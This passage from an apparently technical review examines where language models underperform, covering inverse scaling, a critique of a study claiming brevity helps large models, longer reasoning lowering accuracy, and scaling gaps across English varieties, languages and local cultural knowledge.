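The 3-billion-parameter model was more accurate overall than the 1.5-billion-parameter one but missed at least one product that the smaller model got right. A single mistake determines the horizon, so small differences in it mean little. Rewording the prompt alone moved the 14-billion-parameter model's horizon between 26 and 43.

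The two largest models each missed about 137 of the 9,801 products. If those errors were scattered at random, about one would fall among the 81 products up to 9 × 9. Instead, the first errors came at 34 and 43, so the errors were concentrated among larger numbers. The larger Qwen models' multiplication errors thus look less like scattered gaps than like a limit on ability that rises with model size.

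The newest models that Vendrow and colleagues tested on the second-event and bus questions date from January 2025. Their results cannot show whether the patterns have since disappeared or, if so, why.

Failures that depend on an unstated fact were still common in early 2026. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Only 11 models answered correctly on the first attempt, and only five did so in all ten repeats: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. GPT-5 succeeded seven times out of ten. Size cannot be the main explanation, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite is a small, older model.

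This question could also be called faulty, because it never says where the car is. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) identifies this omission as the cause of the error, but notes that people immediately assume the car is at home. An instruction that made the model state its goal before reasoning produced the right answer every time in a ten-line prompt. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same instruction worked only 0–30% of the time in a 60-line prompt of the kind commercial applications use.

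## Benchmark problems on which smaller models score higher

The wording of a prompt can also determine whether a larger model outscores a smaller one. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports 115 ordinary benchmark problems on which small models outscored large ones. Most of the gap disappeared when the prompts asked for brief answers, and Hakim concludes that the large models could solve the problems but wrote too much. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than it looks, because he chose the problems by their results and his brief prompts changed more than the length of the answers.

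### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Researchers call it inverse scaling when performance falls as models grow. To collect examples, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest with a top prize of $100,000. They received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes but nothing higher, partly because no task convincingly showed serious consequences in the real world. They suspect four causes:

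| Suspected cause | Example of the error |
|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the prompt | Asked for a quote that ends in "heavy", a model completes "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder" |
| Imitation of human mistakes | A model rejects a valid argument that people often get wrong |
| An easier task resembles the real one | A model overlooks the word "not" in a question |
| Correct but misleading examples in the prompt | A model judges a bet by its outcome, because every good bet in the examples won |

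The third cause is easiest to see in the NeQA task, which inserts "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions. One question is what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models choose at random and are right about half the time. Larger models have learned that a beagle is a dog but don't account for the "not", so they choose "dog" and score below chance. A still larger model might handle the negation correctly, and its accuracy would rise again.

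In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then recovered on six of the 11 tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. On several of those six tasks, the largest model still did no better than the smallest, and on NeQA the best result was close to chance. GPT-4 later did well on one of the four tasks where PaLM had kept getting worse, but it scored below chance on the altered quotes, lower than every GPT-3 model.

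Performance can also fall while a single model trains. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points in their training. They used ten of the prize tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The largest model lost accuracy on eight of the 12 tasks, and on five of these, larger models lost more than smaller ones. On a task that requires copying a sentence without correcting its errors, only the largest model got worse, though it had earlier been among the best. All 12 tasks were already known for inverse scaling, so the results don't show how common such losses are on other tasks.

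### Looking for inverse scaling in ordinary benchmarks

Hakim searched existing benchmarks, whereas the contest rewarded people for designing tasks that large models do badly on. He gave 1,485 problems to 31 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and compared the average accuracy of small models (up to 10 billion) with that of large ones (70 billion or more). A problem counts as inverse if the small models' average accuracy is more than five percentage points higher.

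By this rule, 115 problems (7.7%) were inverse, with an average gap of 28.4 points. Large models led by more than five points on 715 problems, about six times as many. On most of the rest, nearly all models succeeded, nearly all failed, or the two groups scored about the same.

Hakim then ran an experiment on the 115 problems with three small and four large models. The control condition used the original prompts. In the brief condition, Hakim asked for a solution in under 50 words for mathematics, an answer of ten words or fewer for reading questions, and a letter with one sentence of explanation for multiple choice. In the third condition, Hakim asked for only the answer.

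| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

Asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points and cut their median answer from 197 tokens to 78. Asking for the answer alone narrowed the gap further, but only because the small models lost more accuracy than the large ones. The results also differed between benchmarks:

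| Benchmark | Inverse problems | Small models' lead, control | Small models' lead, brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

The two reversals that Hakim stresses are based on few problems. The large models' new lead amounts to one problem out of 13 on GSM8K and fewer than two out of 11 on MMLU-STEM.

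He attributes the lack of improvement on BoolQ to the task, since a reader has to combine several sentences of the passage and may need the extra words. The prompts suggest a simpler reason. BoolQ's control prompt already limits the answer to "Yes" or "No", while the brief prompt calls for "Yes or No, and why". The brief condition therefore calls for more text than the control, so BoolQ does not really test the effect of brevity. BoolQ also has the most inverse problems of the benchmarks, although its original prompt called for a one-word answer. The models did not always comply, since answers to its inverse problems averaged about 120 tokens.

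Other measurements also fit poorly with the explanation that long answers cause the inverse problems. If it were correct, models should give longer answers to those problems than to the rest, but the difference was statistically significant only on BoolQ. On GSM8K, answers to the inverse problems were slightly shorter.

### Selection and regression to the mean

When researchers choose problems because one group of models did badly on them, the low scores reflect bad luck as well as real weakness. The bad luck is unlikely to repeat on a fresh test, so the group's score tends to rise even if the models haven't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same effect in leaderboards, where the top model's score usually includes some good luck.

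The effect could be large in Hakim's data because each group contains few models. His methods section gives 10 small and 11 large models, but his list of models contains 19 small and four large. If every model, whatever its size, had a 75% chance of solving each of a set of problems, the 19 small models would lead the four large ones by more than five points on over a third of those problems, and their average lead on that third would be about 25 points. With groups of 10 and 11, that average lead would be a little under 20 points. An average gap of 28.4 points is therefore not much more than chance alone could produce after this kind of selection.

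Hakim reports a very large effect size and p-values below 0.001 for the difference between small and large models on the 115 problems. These figures cannot rule out chance, because he selected the problems for having such a difference. He made no comparison like the one Zhong and colleagues made with mixed groups to separate the true decaying fraction from chance.

His control condition doesn't solve the problem either. It repeats the prompts that he used to select the problems, and the models use greedy decoding, which means they always choose the most probable next token. They should therefore give the same answers as before. The brief condition is thus the first new test on these problems. Any new prompt, even one that did not mention length, would probably have raised the large models' scores somewhat.

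Hakim argues that the large gain for large models and small loss for small ones show that excess length specifically harms large models. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. If there were only four large models, the random variance in their average score would be nearly five times that in the average of the 19 small models, so most of the change on a new test would be a gain for the large models.

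In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured how unstable such selections can be. They sampled 32 answers per mathematics problem from a small Qwen model, listed the problems it solved at most 10% of the time, and then repeated the procedure with the same model. Of the problems on either list, 80% were on both. In another part of the study, the model never answered 218 problems correctly during training, but it solved 116 of them at least once in 128 later attempts. Hakim's selection used only one answer per model.

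Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain all 26.3 points, but the experiment cannot show how much it explains. Hakim could have selected problems using one set of neutral prompts and measured the gap using another, or selected them using half of the models and tested the other half.

He also did not try the brief prompts on the other 1,370 problems. The gain on the 115 inverse problems amounts to about 30 more correct answers per large model, and a drop of 2.2 percentage points in the large models' accuracy on the other problems would cancel it. His advice to ask large models for short answers therefore applies, at most, to problems already known to be inverse.

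### Cut-off and misread answers

A long answer can also lose points even when its reasoning is good. It may reach the test's length limit before the model states a conclusion, or the scoring program may fail to find the conclusion.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, show how severe the first problem can be. They limited Qwen models to 512 tokens on GSM8K, with and without a separate reasoning stage:

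| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 56.9% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 18.4% | 95.5% |

They split accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = F·a + (1 − F)·b

Qwen3 8B finished 37.4% of its answers within the limit. Of the finished answers, 99.0% were correct, compared with 31.8% of the unfinished ones, for an overall accuracy of 56.9%. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model finished only 0.7% of its answers. Qwen3.5's longer reasoning explains the drop in accuracy from 8 to 27 billion parameters better than size does, although Nie and colleagues describe the drop as inverse scaling. The 8B model, the smallest of the three, belongs to an earlier generation, and the larger of the two Qwen3.5 models did slightly better than the smaller one.

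Hakim used the same limit of 512 tokens, but truncation probably affected his results much less. The median answer from his large models was 197 tokens, and in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a 512-token limit cut off only 3% of Qwen3 8B's answers on GSM8K. The limit may matter more for some of his models. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, which Hakim also tested, scored 62.4% on GSM8K with 256 tokens and 76.6% with 512, so some of its answers were probably incomplete at 256 tokens. However, truncation on GSM8K could affect only 13 of the 115 problems.

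A more serious possibility is that the scoring program misreads answers. Hakim's control prompt for multiple-choice problems contains the question and the word "Answer:", with no instruction to give a letter. His program searches for a phrase such as "The answer is (A)" or for a single letter in the last sentence, and marks the response wrong if it finds neither. A model that explains the right answer in words could therefore get no credit. The brief prompt includes an instruction to give "just the letter" and one sentence, so it specifies the format as well as the length. Of the 115 problems, 68 are multiple-choice, including those in the two benchmarks with the widest gaps.

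Those gaps are also suspiciously large. A gap of 71.4 points on ARC-Easy means the large models scored at most 28.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Models with 32 to 405 billion parameters rarely score that low on school science questions.

A similar problem could affect the mathematics results. The search pattern Hakim gives for GSM8K does not allow for commas, so it would extract 1 from "= 1,200" unless one of his other extraction rules caught the error.

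Hakim checked 200 random responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. That accuracy is good for a whole benchmark but not for a small selection of apparent failures. An error rate of 1.5% would produce about 690 misread answers over the study's 46,035 responses. If there were only four large models, they gave roughly 270 wrong answers on the inverse problems, so misreadings could account for many of them. Checking those 270 answers by hand would show how many were misread.

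*CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of how models respond to compressed prompts and answers, found this problem on two of the same benchmarks. On MMLU-STEM, for models that seemed to benefit from shorter responses, the scoring program could find an answer in only 49–85% of normal-length responses, compared with 81–97% of shorter ones. For GPT-4o, the share rose by 17 percentage points. The study therefore reports no gain from brevity where the program failed to find an answer in more than 5% of normal-length responses.

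Misreading can affect either smaller or larger models more. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching program failed to read 21.8% of Llama 3 3B's answers on MMLU but only 0.9% of the 70-billion-parameter model's. In the Apertus family, the failure rate was higher for the larger model, 2.6% at 70 billion parameters compared with 0.8% at 8 billion. The effect depends on the model and probably on the prompt, so these figures can't show which of Hakim's groups was affected more.

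Faulty questions are another possible cause. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) treats a question as suspect if models that do well on the rest of the test tend to miss it. Brief prompts would not correct a wrong answer key, so such errors might explain some of the gap that remained with those prompts but not the part that disappeared.

### Which models count as large

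Two of the four large models in the experiment, Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters) and DeepSeek's model (67 billion), fall below Hakim's threshold of 70 billion. The 44.2-point gap is therefore based on a different size comparison from the 28.4-point gap in the full study.

The gain does not depend on these two models alone. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the study, improved from 41.5% to 67.2% with brief prompts, almost exactly the average gain. But the label "large" is harder to interpret because the only DeepSeek model of 67 billion parameters in Hakim's list is a base model with no post-training, while all three small models have been trained to follow instructions. A base model may keep writing after it has answered, which would lengthen its response and could cause a program that searches the last sentence to miss the answer. These effects would come from the lack of post-training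 rather than from size.

If Hakim followed his own threshold when he selected the problems, he did not use Qwen or DeepSeek to select them. Their low scores on the problems would then be evidence that the gap is not due to chance alone. However, he chose the large models for the experiment partly because they showed the effect strongly, which is a second round of selection. He acknowledges that the 67% reduction in the gap is therefore an upper bound.

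### Longer reasoning that lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) provides better evidence that extra length can cause errors. It used trivial counting questions with irrelevant material in the middle. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add several statements about probabilities, and then ask how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. In its written reasoning, it sometimes considered the simple answer and then returned to the distracting numbers.

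The team also collected five answers to each question from each model and ranked them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. Every question contributes to every rank, so harder questions cannot explain the decline. But a model may write more because it has already made a mistake, so this comparison does not prove that length caused the errors. The experiment in which the team told Claude how much to reason is stronger evidence that it did.

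The same study gives reasons to doubt that long answers explain Hakim's results. Accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on GSM8K and three other arithmetic tests, and it fell very little on the tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. Gema and colleagues had to build new tasks to find a clear decline. But their models, unlike most of Hakim's, had been trained to reason at length.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report losses on ordinary benchmarks. They raised the token limit in steps from 64 to 4,096 and counted problems that a model solved at one limit and missed at a higher one. After they excluded unfinished answers, this still happened on 10.3% of competition mathematics problems for Llama 3.3 70B. They call this overthinking, but it probably comes from small numerical differences between runs on the hosting service. With greedy decoding, the limit only determines where the text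 is cut off, so an answer that finishes within 512 tokens should be identical when the limit is 1,024. Random variation would also explain why 86–94% of the affected problems showed this loss in only one of the four models.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds that accuracy typically rises to a peak and then falls as reasoning gets longer. A common explanation is that splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but adds chances for a mistake. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which more capable models did best with shorter reasoning, presumably because they need fewer steps. This supports the general idea behind Hakim's explanation. If larger models write more on problems where they need less, they could move past the peak while smaller models stay near it.

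### Missing abilities and unsuitable prompts

A wrong answer can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the prompt did not elicit it. If rewording the prompt makes the model reliably correct without giving away anything about the answer, the model already had the ability, because its parameters are the same under every prompt. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model may fail with ten prompts and succeed with an eleventh that nobody tried.

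Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompts for the four prize tasks on which PaLM had kept getting worse with size. The largest model then scored higher on all four, and performance no longer fell across the full range of model sizes on any of them. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, models of every size were almost perfect on the prize's logic task, where large models had often scored near zero. Longer answers therefore helped on these tasks, the opposite of what Hakim recommends.

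However, a solved example may give away the answer as well as elicit an ability. Every correct answer in that logic task is "Yes", so a model could do well by copying the example's answer. A request for brevity doesn't give away the answer, so Hakim's design is better suited to finding hidden abilities, provided the scoring program can read the answers equally well in both conditions.

A model can also get a problem right by guessing. On a yes/no question, a model that guesses independently under each of three prompts has an 87.5% chance of being right at least once. Researchers therefore need to choose the best prompt on one set of problems and test it on another.

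The low-scoring regions in earlier sections mostly come from tests that used a single prompt, so some may disappear with a different prompt. Users who write the kind of prompt that causes these failures will still experience them, and most will not know which wording would have worked.

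## Gaps between subjects, dialects and cultures as compute grows

A better prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned. If the training text contained little about a country, or little writing in its language, the model may do badly there however the user words the request. These low-scoring regions are far larger than the isolated red boxes on the Llama 2 maps, and researchers can define them in advance by subject, dialect, language or culture. Held and colleagues trained 255 models to see whether these gaps close as compute grows. Gaps between academic subjects narrowed, but performance on some varieties of English fell further behind performance on US English. Increasing model size often narrows the gap between languages but does less for knowledge found mainly in local sources.

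### The ratio of two scaling laws

Held and colleagues start from an ordinary power law for each group of prompts:

E(F) = α·F^(−β)

E is the error, F the training compute, α the starting level and β the rate of improvement. One group serves as the baseline (b) and the other as the comparison (c). Dividing the second law by the first gives the relative law:

G(F) = E_c(F) / E_b(F) = γ·F^(Δβ)

Here γ = α_c/α_b and Δβ = β_b − β_c. The ratio falls when the comparison group improves faster than the baseline (Δβ < 0) and rises when it improves more slowly (Δβ > 0).

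If F is measured in multiples of the starting compute, γ is the starting error ratio. If the comparison group starts with 20% more error, γ is 1.2. After a 100-fold increase in compute, Δβ = −0.03 gives a ratio of 1.2 × 100^(−0.03), or 1.045, so the gap shrinks to 4.5%. With Δβ = +0.01, the ratio is 1.257 and the gap grows to about 26%. Both groups can improve even as the gap grows. For example, if β is 0.10 for the baseline and 0.09 for the comparison group, their errors fall by 37% and 34%, respectively.

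This law omits the floor that Hoffmann and colleagues included in theirs, which matters when E is a loss. Suppose two kinds of text have losses of 1.0 and 1.2, with floors of 0.5 and 0.7. If a larger model halves the part above each floor, the losses fall to 0.75 and 0.95. The gap grows from 20% to 27%, even though the model improved equally on both. A widening ratio is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model learns one kind of text more slowly.

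### Academic subjects and varieties of English

The team trained 85 models on each of three text collections: Common Pile (openly licensed and public-domain text), DCLM Baseline (filtered web pages) and Nemotron-CC (web pages plus machine-written rephrasings). Compute budgets ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. At each budget, the team tried several combinations of model size and token count and kept the best, so model size and token count grow together in the main results.

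The researchers measured performance on academic subjects by the loss on MMLU answers, with a prompt format chosen to give smooth curves. The table shows how far each group of subjects trailed science and mathematics at the smallest and largest compute budgets.

| Training data | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 29% → within 5% | 16% → within 5% | 19% → within 5% |
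| DCLM Baseline | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → 0% |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% → 4% | 9% → 0% | 8% → 0% |

Every gap narrowed, but at different speeds. The humanities figures imply a Δβ of about −0.045 on Common Pile but only −0.017 on DCLM. At the DCLM rate, closing the remaining 12% gap would take roughly another 850-fold increase in compute. MMLU's humanities questions include law and philosophy, and Held and colleagues note that web pages contain little good text on either, while Common Pile includes public legal documents. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the losses Held and colleagues quote for Nemotron-CC imply a humanities gap that fell from 29% to 3%, instead of from 21% to 4%.

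For varieties of English, the team measured loss on the written part of the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words of speech and writing per country. Loss fell for every variety, but the gaps with US English moved in different directions:

| Variety | Change in the gap for each tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Canada | Narrows by 0.3–0.5 points |
| Singapore | Roughly constant |
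| Nigeria | Widens by 0.3–0.8 points |
| Sri Lanka | Widens by 0.5–0.9 points |

The fastest widening, 0.9 points, corresponds to a Δβ of only about +0.004, a tenth of the rate at which the humanities gap closed on Common Pile. All the writers had at least a high-school education, so the results are weak evidence about informal speech.

The paper's most striking comparison is inconsistent with the slopes in the table. The paper reports that Nigeria and Singapore start within a point of each other on Common Pile, change places at 6 × 10^19 operations, and are three points apart by 10^20. Those slopes would put them only about 0.2 points apart at 10^20.

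Across ten varieties of English, the rates of change correlated with the number of English speakers online when researchers collected the corpus. The correlation was 0.82 to 0.84, depending on the training data, and each tenfold increase in speakers went with a slope 0.3–0.4 points better. The initial gap showed no clear relationship with the number of speakers. This suggests that a group's share of the training text affects how fast a model improves on that group's English. But with only ten varieties, a correlation of 0.83 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.96. The number of speakers online is also only a rough proxy for the share of text, which the team did not measure directly.

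*DialectLLM* (2026) tests whether models can recognise a dialect from a conversation. Larger models did better, but even the largest were biased towards dialects with plenty of text, and the bias was especially strong for Canadian English. The two Canadian results are compatible, because Canadian writing's resemblance to American writing may make it both easy to predict and hard to identify.

### Adding parameters without adding data

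Because the main experiment increased parameters and data together, Held and colleagues also varied them one at a time. When they increased model size and held the amount of text fixed, the gaps between varieties of English widened much as before. When they gave a 40-million-parameter model more text, all varieties improved together and the gaps hardly changed. They conclude that model size drives the changes in the gaps.

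This could happen if part of the loss depends on model size and is the same for two varieties, while another part depends on how much relevant text the model has seen.

| | Shared part | Data part | Total loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 2.0 and 2.2 | 10% |
| Larger model | 0.5 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 1.5 and 1.7 | 13% |
| More text | 1.0 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 1.5 and 1.6 | 7% |

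Extra parameters remove the error that both varieties share, so the shortage of text accounts for more of the error that remains. But this model explains only half of Held and colleagues' result, because it also predicts that more text should narrow the gap, and they saw no such narrowing.

This is the paper's most direct evidence on parameter count, but it is limited. The text gives the fixed data size as 10 billion tokens, while a caption gives it as about 500 million. The test of added text used only one very small model.

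All the models in the study are small by current standards. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, the study's compute budgets correspond to roughly 90 million to 900 million parameters. Llama 2 70B used about 8,400 times as much compute as the largest budget. If the Sri Lankan gap kept widening by 0.9 points per tenfold increase in compute, it would grow by another 3.5 points over that range, but the experiment cannot show whether the trend continues.

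### Training share and transfer between languages

A model can learn about one language from text in another, so a language's share of the training data understates what the model has to learn from. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured this transfer in 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They replace the number of tokens in the scaling law with an effective amount:

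D_eff = D_own + Σ τ_i·D_i + τ_other·D_other

D_own is the amount of text in the language itself, D_i is the amount in each of three other languages, and D_other is the amount in the rest. Each τ is the value of a token from another language relative to a token of the language's own text. For example, if a language has 1 billion tokens of its own and the model also trains on 20 billion tokens of a related language with τ = 0.1, the effective amount is 3 billion tokens. The full formula also discounts repeated text. Giving three languages their own weights let the law explain 82% of the variation on new language mixtures, up from 66%.

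Transfer was strongest between languages with the same script or family, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese. It was not always mutual, and Urdu and Pashto had negative transfer with every other language in the comparison. Speakers of a language with little text therefore benefit more from a large multilingual training set if related languages are well represented in it.

Models don't seem to improve inherently more slowly in some languages than in others. When Longpre and colleagues trained separate models for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, the scaling curves were nearly parallel. The Hindi and Swahili curves levelled off only when the team ran out of new text and had to repeat the text they had many times.

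A model that learns many languages also has to divide its capacity among them. Longpre and colleagues describe the effect of K languages on the loss for each one as follows:

L = L_inf + A·K^0.11/N^α + B·K^(−0.04)/D^β

D is the amount of text per language. Quadrupling the number of languages raises the size term by about 16% and lowers the data term by about 5%, because training on one language partly helps with others. To keep the loss constant after that increase, a developer would need 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text. More parameters reduce the competition between languages, which should help those with little text. But the formula assumes an equal amount of text in every language, and most training sets are very uneven.

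### Language gaps in larger models

Mathematics problems are useful for comparing languages because the answers do not depend on the country. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) wrote matching versions of 100 school problems in 15 languages and generated 20 variants of each. They tested open models and estimated how size and language affect the odds of a correct answer.

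Larger models had a smaller gap between languages with much and little web text. One standard deviation more web text multiplied the odds of success by 2.2 for an average-sized model and by 1.6 for a model one standard deviation larger. Size did not reduce the separate disadvantage of languages whose grammar differs greatly from English grammar. Together, the two disadvantages are large for some languages. A 32-billion-parameter model performs in Marathi like a 10-billion-parameter model in English. Formatting accounts for some of this disadvantage. Models put their answer in the required box 94.5% of the time in German but only 77.1% in Marathi, and the scoring program counted answers it could not find as wrong.

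In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) took exam questions from 86 countries in 91 languages, translated every question into English, and compared each open model's accuracy on the two versions. In a regression, larger models were more accurate, but there was no reliable evidence that the gap between English and the original language narrowed with model size.

Comparisons within model families look better. In the table, the language gap is accuracy in English minus accuracy in the original language on questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as mathematics and physics questions. The local-knowledge gap is accuracy on widely documented facts about a region minus accuracy on facts found mainly in local sources, both measured in the original language. All figures are in percentage points.

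| Family | Sizes | Language gap | Local-knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B → 27B | 9.2 → 4.0 | 14.4 → 21.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 8B → 32B | 9.6 → 7.3 | 22.8 → 19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B → 70B | 16.3 → 10.1 | 8.9 → 20.1 |
| Aya Expanse | 8B → 32B | 16.5 → 13.0 | 7.6 → 18.5 |
| Apertus | 8B → 70B | 9.2 → 9.2 | 11.1 → 12.9 |

The language gap narrowed in four of the five families, in line with the mathematics results. The ratio of the error rates fell in the same four, though only slightly in some. Differences between developers may have hidden this pattern in the regression. Faulty translations could exaggerate the narrowing by limiting strong models' scores in English. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 81.1% on the original versions of these questions and 75.5% on the English translations.

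Size helps much less when a language has hardly any text. *ADAGE* (2026) tests analogies that depend on cultural knowledge. In Arabic, Gemma 3's score rose from chance at 270 million parameters to 70.1% at 27 billion. In Amharic, the 27-billion-parameter model scored only 41.3%, and most models, whatever their size, stayed near chance.

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, found a similar limit in grammar. They checked whether models give a higher probability to a correct sentence than to one with an agreement error, so guessing scores 50%. Before post-training, the largest models in six families averaged 98% in the seven languages with the most web text and 65% in the 36 with the least. The second group includes extinct languages such as Gothic, for which developers can't collect much more text. A similar shortage of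 text may explain why the multilingual region stayed red on the Llama 2 map.

Post-training can further disadvantage poorly supported languages. Chen and Jumelet measured how much of its above-chance accuracy Gemma 3 lost in post-training. From the 1-billion-parameter model to the 27-billion one, the loss fell from 23% to 7% in the best-supported languages, but only from 36% to 21% in the least-supported ones. The trend in the least-supported languages is uncertain, since their loss was only 12% at 12 billion parameters.

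Newer models have improved more than these comparisons of size suggest. *M-GATE* (2026) tracks translation scores across model releases. The average for languages with little text rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. The average for well-supported languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because it was already close to the maximum. Developers changed their training data and methods between releases, so size may account for little of the gain.

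### Local knowledge and customs

The local-knowledge gap widened with size in four of the five families. Guessing explains some of this, because a small model that scores near 25% on both kinds of question cannot show a large gap. But the trend also appears in the English versions, where the small models did better. The gap grew from 20 to 28 points for Gemma 3 and from 22 to 27 for Llama 3.1. Larger models seem to learn well-documented facts about a region faster than facts that appear mainly in local sources.

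The language of the question also matters more for this kind of knowledge. All four leading commercial models that Romanou and colleagues tested answered regional questions better in the original language than in English. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) finds the same for most culture-specific questions, and that the local language's advantage tended to grow with model size in four model families. An English-only test could therefore underestimate what a large model knows about other countries.

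Some local facts seem to be missing from models of every size. Romanou and colleagues looked for regional questions on which 23 models together did no better than chance in either language. These made up 13.6% of the total, but over 30% in a few countries. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares. Wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern, so some of these questions may be faulty.

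*CultureForest* (2026) tests whether models can both know and apply customs. It has 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions, each based on three norms. One question is about how a young man in Kabul should greet a female cousin at a family party. In the three answer formats, models choose the one acceptable behaviour out of four, judge each of the four separately, or write their own advice, which a small model scores from −100 to 100. The table compares two Qwen3.5 models and gives the gap in points between the best and worst country.

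| Format | Average, 0.8B | Average, 27B | Country gap, 0.8B | Country gap, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one | 58.6 | 94.6 | 19.3 | 20.5 |
| Judge all four | 7.3 | 50.8 | 17.3 | 50.6 |
| Write an answer | 18.1 | 49.4 | 100.9 | 78.2 |

The paper concludes that scaling does not reduce the imbalance between countries and that the gap widens when models judge each option. The widening is partly an effect of the percentage scale, because when the average is 7%, no country can be more than 7 points below it. In the written format, however, the larger model has the smaller gap.

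The gap between countries persists most clearly in the multiple-choice format, where it is about 20 points for both models. But the larger model makes far fewer errors, with an average error rate of 5.4%, and the rate for its worst country must be at least 20.5%, nearly four times the average. For the small model, the worst country's error rate can be at most 1.5 times the average. The worst-served country has fallen further behind in relative terms, even though its users probably get much better answers than before.

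Leading models also tend to do badly on the same countries. The correlations between their country rankings were mostly between 0.52 and 0.76 when the models judged each option, and ranged from 0.72 to 0.98 when they wrote answers. However, one model graded all the written answers, so its biases could have raised the agreement there. Questions about some countries may also be harder.

Models that score low on written advice have rarely recommended something offensive. GPT-5.2 violated only 0.5% of the strict norms, but in 33% of cases its answer neither followed nor broke the norm. Models judged each option better when the prompt included the three relevant norms, so a search tool could fix part of the weakness. But knowledge alone does not determine success, since GPT-5.2 had knowledge of the fewest norms among the leading models in that comparison and was still the most accurate.

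## Rare skills and the smooth loss curve

A shortage of relevant text helps explain why models do badly on analogies in Amharic and on local facts about Ghana. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues extends this idea to everything a language model learns. It treats each piece of knowledge or skill as something a model either has or lacks, and assumes that models learn the common ones first. The average loss then falls smoothly with size, while a rare skill stays missing until a model is large enough to learn it. Tests of factual recall support the role of frequency, but the evidence that models learn each skill all at once is much weaker.

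### From missing skills to a power law

Michaud and colleagues call an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill a quantum, by analogy with Planck's packets of energy. One quantum might retrieve a single fact, and another might continue a numbered list. Well-trained models learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which text calls for them follows a power law:

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

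Here p_k is the probability that a randomly chosen prediction depends on the k-th most common skill, and ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the simplest version, each prediction depends on only one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. A model that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

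The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that depend on skills the model lacks. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a)/(α·ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α)

If every skill takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for N/C skills, so its loss exceeds the floor a by an amount proportional to N^(−α). This is the usual scaling law.

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the fall in loss with parameter count in the Pythia models. Since 10^(−0.083) is 0.83, a model with ten times the parameters still has 83% of the reducible loss, the part above the floor. A model needs about 70 times the parameters (100^(1/1.083)) to learn a skill 100 times rarer than the last one it learned.

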